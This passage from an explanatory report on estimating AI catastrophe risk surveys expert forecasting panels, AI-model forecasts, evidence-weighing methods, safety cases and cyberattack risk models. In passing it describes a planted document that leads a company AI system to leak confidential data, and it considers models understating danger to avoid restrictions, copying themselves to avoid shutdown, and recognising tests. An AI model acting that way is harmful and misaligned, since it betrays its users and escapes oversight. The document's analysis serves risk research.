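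Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 18 figures into one probability of catastrophe, because the risks probably overlap and the panel never estimated the joint probability. If the risks were independent, 18 chances of 10% would make at least one catastrophe 85% likely. Saeri and colleagues also describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and note that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts.

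The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel began with 339 experts from industry, academia and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). In May and June 2026, it estimated the probability that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. The median estimate was 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

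The institute had asked about almost the same event in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants included AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records on short-range political and economic questions. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win prizes for good ones. The median estimate for 2100 was 12% among the AI experts and 2.13% among the superforecasters, according to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute.

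Forecasts for distant dates such as 2100 can't be checked in time to reward the best forecaster, so the organisers asked participants to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and scored them on that. This "reciprocal scoring" is a kind of substitute for Cooke's seed questions. The five AI experts in the top fifth on this measure had a median of 3%, a quarter of the figure for all the AI experts. But five people is a tiny group, and the method rewards knowing other people's opinions. Superforecasters scored better overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who are a fairly small group and often discuss forecasts with each other.

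In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 "concerned" and 11 "skeptical" participants for eight weeks of reading, written debate and video calls. Its report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, is the source of the 250-fold difference that Lohn discusses. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but their estimates had barely changed.

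| Exercise | Panel | Event | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT–Queensland Delphi, 2025 | 272 experts, 34–163 per risk | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm | 2030 | At least 10% for 18 of 24 risks (means) |
| LEAP, 2026 | AI experts | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2030; 2050 | 0.3%; 2% (medians) |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | 30 AI experts | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2030; 2050; 2100 | 0.35%; 5%; 12% (medians) |
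| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | 88 superforecasters | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2030; 2050; 2100 | 0.01%; 0.73%; 2.13% (medians) |
| Disagreement study, 2023 | 11 concerned, 11 skeptical | AI causes an existential catastrophe | 2100 | 25% and 0.10% at the start, 20% and 0.12% at the end (medians) |

### How much of the spread is definition?

The highest figure in the Delphi study, 21.5% by 2030, is about 70 times LEAP's 0.3% for the same year, but the two panels answered very different questions. LEAP's threshold was a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, while the Delphi study's was one million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, even if nobody died. MIT FutureTech's severity scale for the study also includes global democratic collapse. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) nevertheless opened by describing harm that "could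 kill millions".

LEAP shows how much the definition of catastrophe affects the estimate, because the same survey included a smaller event. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The same panel's figure for the death of a tenth of humanity by that date was 2%.

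A rougher comparison is possible for the near term. The experts gave a one-in-four chance that the smaller event would happen by 2031, apparently assuming that it happens at all. A quarter of 62% is about 15%, or some 50 times LEAP's figure for the larger catastrophe by 2030. The difference in definitions could therefore account for most of the 70-fold gap between the studies. It probably accounts for somewhat less than 50-fold, because 50 deaths is a much lower bar than a million, and because the Delphi study reports means and LEAP reports medians. Among the AI researchers in the 2023 survey, the mean and median differed by a factor of three. A fair guess is that definitions explain a factor of 20 to 50, leaving a factor of 1.5 to 4 for everything else.

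The next table gives other comparisons in which only one thing changes.

| What changes | What stays the same | Estimates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths or $100 billion → 10% of humanity | LEAP experts, by 2050 | 62% → 2% | 31 |
| 10% of humanity → fewer than 5,000 survivors | Tournament AI experts, by 2100 | 12% → 3% | 4 |
| Deadline of 2050 → 2030 | LEAP experts, 10% of humanity | 2% → 0.3% | 7 |
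| Rapid → slow AI progress | LEAP experts, 10% of humanity by 2050 | 5% → 1% | 5 |
| AI experts → superforecasters | Tournament, fewer than 5,000 survivors by 2100 | 3% → 0.38% | 8 |
| Concerned → skeptical | Disagreement study, existential catastrophe by 2100 | 25% → 0.10% | 250 |

In the last row, both groups answered the same question, so the wording can't explain the gap unless they read it differently, as Lohn suspects some experts do. The gap is also wider than it normally is between experts, because the institute recruited these people for their disagreement.

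The two groups' estimates were closer when the question covered the next thousand years and counted large falls in population or wellbeing as well as extinction. The concerned group gave 40% and the skeptics gave 30%. Both groups thought AI was about 90% likely to outperform humans at nearly all economically important thinking by 2100. Much of their disagreement was about speed. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic expected this in 2450.

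The groups also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether independent testers would report that a model could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap. This partly supports the complaint in Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that there is no validated method for producing such numbers. The complaint is weaker for smaller harms, because events will show fairly soon who was right.

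Even professional forecasters can misdescribe what a number measures. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP asked its panellists what share of them would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% probability of rapid progress. It corrected the wording after readers objected in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

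### AIRO: forecasts from AI models

Panels are slow, and people get tired of answering questions. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which collects forecasts from AI models instead. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) explains the procedure. AIRO uses the four models with the highest scores on an index of general capability, with no more than one from each model family. Each model estimates the probability of many events over periods from six months to the end of the century, and AIRO reports the unweighted median. At launch, the models were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

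The median forecast for the chance that AI causes the death of at least 10% of humanity was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The middle two must average 6%, so the mean of all four is 5.25%. With so few models, replacing one can change the median even if nothing in the world has changed.

AIRO also covers smaller losses. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, considers this an advantage because people can observe smaller losses and may learn from them about larger ones. The definitions still need care, because the thresholds equate deaths with damage at very different rates. One of AIRO's thresholds equates 100,000 deaths with $220 billion in damage, or $2.2 million per death. The Delphi study's thresholds imply $100,000 per death, and LEAP's smaller event implies $2 billion.

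The case for using the models' forecasts rests on their record on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasts about real events, where a model matched the superforecasters in July 2026. Conditional questions ("if X happens, how likely is Y?") may be harder. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the institute tested models on these about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. AIRO uses conditional questions to estimate how the risk depends on AI progress. Each model's estimate of the probability of catastrophe by 2030 was about 1.4 times as high under the assumption that progress would be faster than the model had forecast.

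### Can the systems under assessment be the assessors?

AIRO uses AI systems to estimate how dangerous AI is. People might worry that a model would understate the danger to avoid restrictions, or because of how its developer trained it. A model with such a motive would be least reliable when a warning was especially important.

There is some evidence that the published estimates are not kept low to reassure people. AIRO's 6% for 2050 is three times the LEAP experts' 2%. Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 language models and found that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. But nobody knows what an unbiased estimate would be, so an estimate above the human one could still be too low.

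A more serious worry is that the models' answers repeat what people have already written. In Kauk's study, the models' median answer was 10%, and 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. For human researchers, 90% of answers fell between 0% and 70%. The models' explanations included references to surveys, experts, forecasts or similar sources 18% of the time. Kauk concludes that the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgements.

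The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave probabilities of 0.35%, 5% and 12% for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and AIRO's estimates for nearly the same event are 0.47%, 6% and 12.3%. The match could be a coincidence, but the tournament results have been public since 2023, and the models may have learned from them. If so, treating AIRO as confirmation of the experts' forecasts would count the same opinions twice.

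The models also tend to make the same mistakes as one another. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared three older models from different companies on 568 forecasting questions with known answers. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If the errors of AIRO's four models were equally correlated, averaging them would reduce random error only as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasters (4 / (1 + 3 × 0.77)). Four people whose errors had a correlation of 0.2 would be equivalent to 2.5 independent forecasters. AIRO's models are newer and may be less alike, but all four come from only two companies.

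Defenders of AIRO can reply that human panels have the same problems to a lesser degree. Experts read each other's work, Delphi studies show them each other's answers, and some panellists work for AI developers. A forecaster who relies on published opinion can still be accurate, and the ForecastBench result is evidence that the models are accurate, whatever they learned from. These are good reasons to use AIRO, especially at the first stage of an assessment, where a quick and cheap estimate is valuable, but it seems fair to count it as closer to one extra expert than four. The models of cyberattack risk described later raise the same issue because they also use simulated experts.

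Kauk suggests leaving the published estimates out of a model's training data to see whether its answer stays the same.

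## How is mixed evidence weighed when no single study settles the question?

An expert estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe has usually looked at several kinds of evidence that point in different directions. For example, a model may do well on a hacking test, while professional testers fail to get it to carry out an attack and news reports describe criminals using an older version. The expert has to decide how much weight to give each piece of evidence and whether two of them are the same evidence in different forms.

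### Assemble, weigh, integrate

*Guidance on the use of the weight of evidence approach* (Hardy, Benford and colleagues, 2017) sets out EFSA's general procedure for mixed evidence, which has three steps: assembling the evidence, weighing it and integrating it.

Assessors first search for evidence, choose what to include, and list what they leave out. They then sort the included evidence into "lines of evidence", each containing evidence of a similar type. Some lines are standalone, so each could answer the question by itself. For example, two separate tests of a model's hacking ability are standalone evidence about that ability. Other lines are complementary and only give an answer together. A toxicologist needs to know both how harmful a chemical is and how much of it people eat. Similarly, an assessor of AI misuse needs to know what the model can do and how many people want to do harm with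 it.

Assessors weigh evidence by its reliability and its relevance. Reliability is how closely the evidence matches the thing it describes. Relevance is how much the evidence would help answer the question if it were perfectly reliable. A hacking test can measure performance on its own tasks very accurately and still have little relevance to attacks on real hospitals.

The last step is to combine the evidence into a range of possible answers, with a probability for each if assessors can estimate one. A well-defined question has only one right answer, so if the evidence still conflicts after assessors have allowed for its known flaws, they may have missed a flaw or asked too broad a question. Hardy and colleagues warn against dismissing a result just because it doesn't fit. Suppose a model scores well on biology questions, but novices who use it do no better in a laboratory than novices who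 don't. Both results could be right if the model mainly helps people who already have laboratory skills. The assessors should then ask about novices and experts separately.

Hardy and colleagues prefer statistical methods to discussion where the data allow, but they point out that the usual ways of pooling studies capture only the flaws that show up as variation in the data. If ten studies share a bias, they will agree with one another and the pooled result will look precise. Assessors also have to allow for studies that nobody has done. Because their results are unknown, the range of possible answers stays wider in both directions. A useful final check is to leave out one line of evidence at a time and see how much the conclusion changes.

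### What each kind of AI evidence can show

Suppose we want to know whether a new model would help a moderately skilled criminal group break into a hospital's network within a year of the model's release. The table gives a rough first weighing of four common kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Reliability | Relevance to the hospital question |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | High for the tasks in the test, unless the answers were in the training data | Low, because the tasks are short and artificial |
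| Red-teaming | High if the attack works, low if it fails | Moderate, because the testers are skilled but the targets are often simulated |
| Uplift trial | Depends on the number of participants | High, because it measures the difference the model makes |
| Incident reports | Low, because reporting is patchy | High for the attackers, lower for the model, which is usually an older one |

Benchmarks are standard sets of tasks that make models easy to compare. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) lists several weaknesses. Some benchmarks that supposedly measure safety mostly measure general capability, so a more capable model looks safer. New models also reach human-level scores within months of a test's release, after which it does little to show where their limits are. Benchmark scores also don't show how readily a model would use its abilities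 to pursue a goal. Turning a score into a probability for a risk model is a separate problem.

In red-teaming, people or other AI systems try to make a model do something harmful. Success shows that the model can do it, but after a failure the testers often can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or they didn't find a way to elicit it. More capable models may also recognise that they are being tested. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore regard red-teaming, like benchmarks, as setting only a lower bound on what a model can do.

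A positive test result can change a risk estimate much more than a negative one, as an invented example shows. Assessors think there is a 10% chance that a model can carry out a certain attack, or odds of 1 to 9. If the model has the ability, the testers have a 60% chance of finding it. If it doesn't, they have a 2% chance of wrongly reporting that it does. A positive report is therefore 30 times as likely if the ability is real (0.60/0.02). Multiplying the odds by this factor, called the likelihood ratio, gives new odds of 30 to 9, or a probability of 77%. A negative report has a likelihood ratio of 0.41 (0.40/0.98) and lowers the probability only to 4.3%. For a single negative report to lower it to 0.1%, the testers would have to miss a real ability less than 0.9% of the time. Negative reports from six independent teams with the original error rates would also bring it below 0.1%, but teams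 that use the same tools tend to miss the same things.

In an uplift trial, some participants attempt a task with the AI model and others attempt it without. The trial captures problems that tests of the model alone miss, such as users misunderstanding good advice. But it covers only the scenarios that the researchers chose, and volunteers with a few hours to spare may behave very differently from committed attackers. Small trials also give imprecise estimates of how much the model helps. If 2 of 20 people succeed without the model and 4 of 20 succeed with it, the model appears to double the success rate, but the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 0.4 to 10.

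Of the four, only incident reports come from real attackers and real defences. They can show that a kind of harm is possible, but they are a poor basis for estimating its rate because they include only attacks that someone noticed, linked to AI and made public. An increase in reports might come from more attacks or from better reporting. An unreleased model also has no record outside its developer. Wisakanto and colleagues use collections of incidents mainly for ideas about what could go wrong.

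### When two findings are really one

Assessors using likelihood ratios also need to know how their findings are related. Suppose they start with a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99, that a model can break into a company's network without human help. A benchmark result has a likelihood ratio of 5, and a red-team result considered alone has a ratio of 3.

| What the red-team result adds to the benchmark | Combined ratio | Odds | Probability |
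|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence (ratio 3) | 15 | 15 to 99 | 13% |
| Some new evidence (ratio 1.5) | 7.5 | 7.5 to 99 | 7% |
| Nothing new (ratio 1) | 5 | 5 to 99 | 5% |

If the red team only reran the benchmark's tasks, the assessors should keep their estimate at 5%, because counting the same result twice would make the risk look almost three times as high. The same mistake can make a model look safe if assessors count five failed tests as separate evidence when all five used the same poor tools.

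Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, give the general rule that a new finding adds most support to a claim when it would be unexpected given the earlier evidence alone, but expected if the claim were also true. This favours different kinds of evidence over more of the same kind.

Related findings can also be stronger evidence together than separately. For example, a model's high score on a test is much more convincing if the test's questions were absent from its training data, even though their absence alone is not evidence about the model's abilities.

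The ratios are hard to justify because nobody has a collection of AI models known to have, or to lack, the ability to cause a catastrophe. A medical researcher, by contrast, can try a test on people known to have a disease and people known not to. If the benchmark's ratio could be anywhere from 2 to 10 and the red team's from 1.5 to 6, the probability could be from 3% to 38%, even if the findings are independent.

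### Banded estimates

When the inputs are this uncertain, assessors can at least try to get the order of magnitude right. Wisakanto and colleagues adapted probabilistic risk assessment, a method from nuclear power and aerospace, to do this for AI. Assessors assign each scenario a likelihood band and a severity band, and write down their evidence and assumptions.

Assessors look for hazards under four headings: the model's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect. They imagine each item at its highest plausible level, with everything else unchanged, and ask what new harm becomes possible. They consider harm from success as well as failure. A model that is very good at planning might help someone attack critical infrastructure, while one with a poor grasp of cause and effect might make disastrous decisions in running a nuclear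 plant. They can then look at combinations, such as strong reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a network.

Assessors next trace the path from the model to the harm, either forwards from an ability or backwards from a disaster, asking what would have to happen first. In one example, an attacker plants a document in the files that a company's AI system consults. The system later retrieves it, follows an instruction hidden in the text and forwards confidential data to an outsider. Assessors then estimate the probability of each step, given that the earlier ones have happened. If a red team got past a safety filter in 30% of its attempts, that result is partial evidence for one step and not an estimate for the whole path.

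The likelihood scale has nine levels. Level 8 covers probabilities of 1 in 10 and above, and each level below it covers a range ten times lower, down to level 1, which runs from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million. Level 0 covers probabilities below 1 in a trillion. No level covers the gap between levels 0 and 1, but nobody could justify such a precise figure for AI. The low bands are much finer than those on EFSA's standard scale.

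Severity has six levels, with thresholds for deaths, money and several other kinds of harm.

| Severity level | Deaths (at least) | Damage (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | $200 million |
| 3. Severe | 700 | $7 billion |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion |

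Levels 1, 2, 3 and 5 equate one death with $10 million, but level 4 uses $1 million, apparently because a zero is missing.

A grid converts each pair of bands into an overall risk level from 0 to 9, which loses a lot of information. A 10% chance of 700 deaths (70 expected deaths) and a 0.9% chance of nearly 500 million deaths (almost 4.5 million expected deaths) both get a 7. Anyone using the results for a decision like the release example would need the original bands, not just the risk level.

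Probability bands also widen quickly when assessors multiply them. If three steps each have a probability between 1% and 10%, their combined probability is between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 1,000, which covers three likelihood levels.

If team members disagree, they compare their reasoning and then use the highest remaining estimate. The summary also reports the highest risk level in each group of scenarios. This prevents averaging from hiding a serious risk, but it doesn't account for how risks add up. Twenty independent scenarios with a 0.5% chance each give a 9.5% chance that at least one happens, which is one likelihood level higher than any scenario alone.

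The method comes in eleven versions, from a quick scan to a detailed study of how hazards interact. Assessors choose one before they start, based on their available time and expertise. The quick scan would suit the start of a staged assessment.

Wisakanto and colleagues describe the software as an early version in initial user testing and accept that nobody can properly validate estimates for events that have never happened. They also worry that the ready-made examples could keep assessors from thinking of stranger ones. The bands are probably most useful in the second stage of an assessment, where a rough figure and a clear list of assumptions are often enough.

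### Safety cases

In a safety case, a developer argues that a system is safe enough for a particular use and backs each step of the argument with evidence. The developer has to persuade a reader that the system won't cause harm, whereas a risk assessor looks for ways it could. Google DeepMind has applied the idea to loss of control, which a later section covers.

Barrett and colleagues studied a safety case for cyber misuse. Its main claim, that releasing a model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", is based on the argument that the model lacks the necessary abilities. But nobody can test a model for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of. For these, the safety case relies on the developer noticing the new attack and taking the model offline within seven days. This only works if monitoring detects every such attack within one day, the developer quickly reviews the safety case, the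 emergency shutdown works, and there is no delay between these steps.

Anything that casts doubt on part of the argument is a "defeater". For example, tests may show that the shutdown procedure works, but staff might not follow it under pressure. Developers want their argument to succeed, so Barrett and colleagues recommend that other people look for flaws in it, first inside the company and then outside. They compare this to a trial, in which the biases of the defence and prosecution partly cancel out. They also cite an outside review of a missile defence system, which found that the system might launch by accident.

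Analysts estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true, then combine these estimates into a probability for the whole. Barrett and colleagues illustrate this with 60% for the monitoring, 90% for the review and 80% for the shutdown. If these are independent and nothing else can go wrong, multiplying them gives 43%. Analysts can also add up the chances that each part is false (40%, 10% and 20%) and subtract the total from 100%. This gives 30%, which is a lower bound even if the parts aren't independent.

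The study's main numerical finding is that small doubts add up quickly. Its fragment of a safety case had seven parts, and 95% confidence in the conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each. If confidence in each part is 95%, multiplying the seven together gives only 70% for the whole. A full safety case has many more parts, some of which are predictions about attackers and new technology.

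A system can be safe even if the argument for its safety is wrong, so a 5% doubt about the argument doesn't imply a 5% chance of disaster. But when the possible harm is catastrophic, the argument needs much more than 95% confidence. Suppose that a flaw in the argument would always lead to catastrophe, and that the developer wants to keep the risk below the 1 in 10,000 break-even point from the release example. Each of the argument's seven parts would then need about 99.9986% confidence, which is far more than any test of a frontier model supports.

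Barrett and colleagues note that it might help to structure the case differently, using two independent arguments that are each enough to establish the claim. If each argument had a 90% chance of being right, the developer could be 99% confident in the claim. The gain would be smaller if both arguments relied on the same tests.

Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 safety practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantified confidence and only one had a positive view. The designers of the method Barrett and colleagues used say its results are only good for comparing arguments or deciding which part of an argument to work on. Barrett and colleagues still recommend the exercise, because looking for doubts improves the argument even when the final number isn't credible.

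Wisakanto and colleagues warn that a developer can make a safety case easier to write by defining the model's use too narrowly, which leaves dangerous uses out of the argument. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge a circularity in the cyber example. The developer relies on monitoring because it can't foresee new kinds of attack, but it can't be sure that monitoring will detect them without knowing what they are.

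### Belief and Plausibility

If an engineer has 60% confidence in a monitoring system, the other 40% could mean that it often fails or that nobody has checked it thoroughly. For AI catastrophe, Lohn proposes separating these possibilities with three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I).

Belief is C, the strength of the evidence for catastrophe. Plausibility is 1 − N, what the evidence against catastrophe doesn't rule out. To return to a single probability, Lohn sets ignorance aside and divides C by C + N. For the die with three hidden faces, this gives (1/6) / (3/6), or 1/3, as before.

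| Triplet [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability, C / (C + N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |
| [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 0.05% | 99.85% | 25% |
| [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.05% | 50.05% | 0.1% |

The first two triplets are the two readings of a 25% estimate described earlier. They give the same probability because 0.25 / 1 and 0.001 / 0.004 are both 0.25. The last two rows show that the "concerned" and "skeptical" groups could see equally strong evidence for catastrophe, despite the 250-fold gap in their probabilities, and differ only in how strong they think the evidence against it is. Nobody asked them the extra questions needed to check this.

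Analysts can combine triplets from independent sources with Dempster's rule. Suppose Anna has some evidence for a catastrophe and none against it, and gives [0.2, 0, 0.8]. Ben has evidence against it and gives [0, 0.6, 0.4]. One way to think of this is that Anna's evidence has a 20% chance of being sound and Ben's has a 60% chance, and unsound evidence shows nothing either way. There are four combinations:

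| | Ben's evidence is sound (0.6) | Ben's evidence shows nothing (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's evidence is sound (0.2) | Contradiction: 0.12 | Catastrophe: 0.08 |
| Anna's evidence shows nothing (0.8) | No catastrophe: 0.48 | Ignorance: 0.32 |

Two contradictory findings can't both be right, so Dempster's rule removes the 0.12 assigned to the contradiction and divides the other three numbers by the remaining 0.88. The result is about 0.09 for the claim, 0.55 against it and 0.36 uncommitted, which means a Belief of 9% and a Plausibility of 45%. Yager's rule instead treats the contradiction as ignorance and adds it to the uncommitted share, which gives 0.08, 0.48 and 0.44 and a Plausibility of 52%.

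### Objections and the Bayesian reply

Dempster's rule can give absurd results when sources strongly disagree. In an example adapted from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one investigator is 99% sure that sabotage caused an accident and gives 1% to a software fault. Another is 99% sure that it was human error and also gives 1% to a software fault. The rule removes every combination in which they disagree. Only the software fault remains, so it gets 100% Belief even though both investigators thought it very unlikely. Yager's rule avoids this by assigning 99.99% to ignorance. Lohn concedes that the methods can produce paradoxical results and that no rule is best in every case.

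The results also depend heavily on how analysts interpret the belief that an expert doesn't assign to catastrophe. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, Dempster's rule gives a combined Belief of 32%. If they represent certainty that there will be no catastrophe, it gives 4.2%. Both calculations assume that the experts have independent evidence, which is doubtful when most people in the field have read the same papers. For experts who share their evidence, Lohn suggests a form of averaging instead.

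Researchers also do not agree on how to turn a triplet into a decision. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) describes Philippe Smets's proposal to represent evidence with Belief but convert it to a probability whenever someone has to act. His method divides the ignorance equally among the possible outcomes. *An introduction to DSmT* (2009) presents this as a prudent compromise between relying on Belief and relying on Plausibility.

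The choice could determine whether a developer releases a model. Suppose the triplet is [0.00001, 0.99, 0.00999] and the break-even probability is again 1 in 10,000.

| Number used for the decision | Value | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | 0.001% | Release |
| Lohn's probability, C / (C + N) | 0.001% | Release |
| Smets's probability, C + I/2 | 0.5% | Delay |
| Plausibility | 1% | Delay |

Another problem with Smets's method is that the answer depends on how people list the outcomes. With the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], dividing the ignorance between "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" gives catastrophe a probability of about 50%. If someone splits "no catastrophe" into "AI brings great benefits" and "AI changes little", catastrophe receives a third of the ignorance and its probability falls to 33%. Smets knew about this and assumed that people would agree on a list before making a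 decision.

Bayesians reply that ordinary probability can already show how much someone knows. Two analysts who both put the annual chance of some event at 25% would make the same choice today, but they may revise that estimate by different amounts later. If one gives it the weight of 400 years of observation and the other the weight of four, then after four more years without the event, the formula used earlier for clean records lowers the first analyst's estimate to 24.8% and the second's to 12.5%.

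Lohn answers that this requires analysts to choose a particular probability distribution, usually without good grounds. That criticism is fair, as the large differences between supposedly neutral priors showed. But deciding to release or delay a model still implies a judgement about the break-even point. It seems sensible to report Belief and Plausibility alongside a probability, and to use the probability for the decision. Judea Pearl, whom Lohn quotes, often criticises Belief and Plausibility but calls them "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". Large ignorance is also a reason to ask whether another study could change the decision, and that ignorance is hard to see when only a probability of 25% is reported.

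## How do formal models estimate the risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks?

Cyberattacks have produced the most data of the three hazards, and criminals and spies already use AI to carry them out. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in a data extortion campaign against 17 organisations in one month of 2025. Later that year, investigators found that AI had carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work in a state-sponsored group's spying campaign.

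SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, published one of the first attempts to estimate the risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks in dollars. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out six steps: choose scenarios, break each one into parts, estimate the risk without AI, choose tests of AI ability, estimate how AI changes each part, and combine the estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of attack.

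### Four factors

SaferAI calculates the expected annual loss from one kind of attack by multiplying four factors. The table gives an invented example.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups attempting the attack | 50 | 75 |
| Attempts per group per year | 4 | 6 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 3% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.1 million |
| Expected annual loss | $4 million | $14.9 million |

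No factor rises by more than 50%, but the expected loss is 3.7 times as high. A laboratory test that measured only the success rate would miss most of the increase.

Separating the factors also shows how much each one contributes to an increase. Murray and colleagues calculate these shares by comparing the logarithms of the changes, since logarithms turn multiplication into addition. In this example, each of the first three factors accounts for 31% of the increase, and the damage per success accounts for 7%. A company may need to respond differently if it faces more attacks of the same quality than if the attacks get better but their number stays the same.

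### Breaking an attack into steps

SaferAI describes each scenario by its attacker, its target and the type of attack. It classifies attackers on the think tank RAND's five-level scale, which runs from OC1 (hobbyists) to OC5 (the top-priority operations of the most capable states). The categories give 560 possible combinations. The modellers removed unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure, and those where they did not expect AI to make a noticeable difference. They favoured attacks that had been common in the past.

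They then split the chance of success into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 "tactics". Examples are initial access (getting into a network), lateral movement (spreading from one computer to others) and exfiltration (copying data out). The modellers include a tactic only if failing at it would end the attack.

A formal model of a cyberattack can resemble a fault tree, which analysts build by starting with the final event and working backwards to its causes, joining them with AND and OR gates. Suppose a ransomware gang must get into a network, spread through it and lock the files. It has a 10% chance of getting in by deceiving an employee and a 5% chance of getting in through a flaw in a public website. Either route is enough, so an OR gate joins them. If the gang can try both and the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is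 1 − 0.9 × 0.95, or 14.5%. Once inside, the gang has a 40% chance of spreading through the network and then a 70% chance of locking the files. An AND gate joins the three steps because all of them must succeed, so the chance that the attack works is 0.145 × 0.4 × 0.7, or about 4.1%.

SaferAI adds a "CHOICE" gate for cases where trying one route rules out the others. If the gang could try only one of the two routes, and chose each half the time, its chance of getting in would fall to 7.5%.

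Analysts build an event tree in the other direction, from a first event to its possible consequences. For example, they might start with 1,000 infected computers. Security software stops the attack on 800 of them, and staff contain it on another 100. Of the remaining 100 victims, 60 restore their files from backups and 40 suffer the full loss. Analysts can compare defences by changing one branch and seeing how many victims remain. Jackson and colleagues trace both methods to the 1975 American study of reactor accidents, which was the first to use them on a large scale.

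Murray and colleagues mostly model attacks at the level of tactics, treating each tactic as a simple success or failure, rather than mapping every route into a company. A detailed map would be of limited use because company networks differ, so one "typical" network would represent few of them, and data on specific setups are sparse. This binary treatment leaves out partial successes. For example, a gang that wanted all of a company's files might get only 60% of them and still have enough for blackmail.

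### The risk without AI

The modellers estimate the baseline risk from crime statistics, case studies and reports from security companies, mostly from the two or three years before attackers widely used AI. An outside specialist reviews each scenario.

Cyberattacks are common, but the data on them are poor. Attackers publish little, and mainly about their successes, while victims often hide attacks to protect their reputations. Different sources also give very different values for the same statistic. Estimating a base rate for cyberattacks therefore takes a lot of judgement, although there are some data to check the estimate against. The base rate will also become harder to update. Jackson and colleagues point out that as attackers use AI in less obvious ways, it will be difficult to find recent attacks that were carried out without it.

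SaferAI tested whether its review process would catch bad numbers by giving a cybersecurity expert a scenario with 12 probabilities. It had falsified three of the probabilities and the reasons given for them.

| Step | Original best guess | False best guess | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution (running the attacker's code) | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high; perhaps 60% |
| Privilege escalation (gaining administrator rights) | 70% | 90% | A little high |
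| Collection (gathering files to steal) | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be much of an obstacle for attackers |

The reviewer objected to all three false estimates and correctly judged whether each was too high or too low. Murray and colleagues conclude that the process works as planned, at least for cyberattacks. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one reviewer and three estimates. A reviewer who catches only 37% of errors would still catch all three 5% of the time. SaferAI had also warned him that the scenario might contain false values, which would make most people more suspicious. The published results cover only the false estimates, so they don't show how many of the nine genuine ones he also questioned.

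The false numbers also show why someone has to check each step individually. The three original guesses multiply to 32%, and the three false ones multiply to 19%. One false guess was too low by a factor of 3.6, but the other two were too high and offset much of the error. Someone who saw only the 19% might have found it plausible.

### From test scores to attacks

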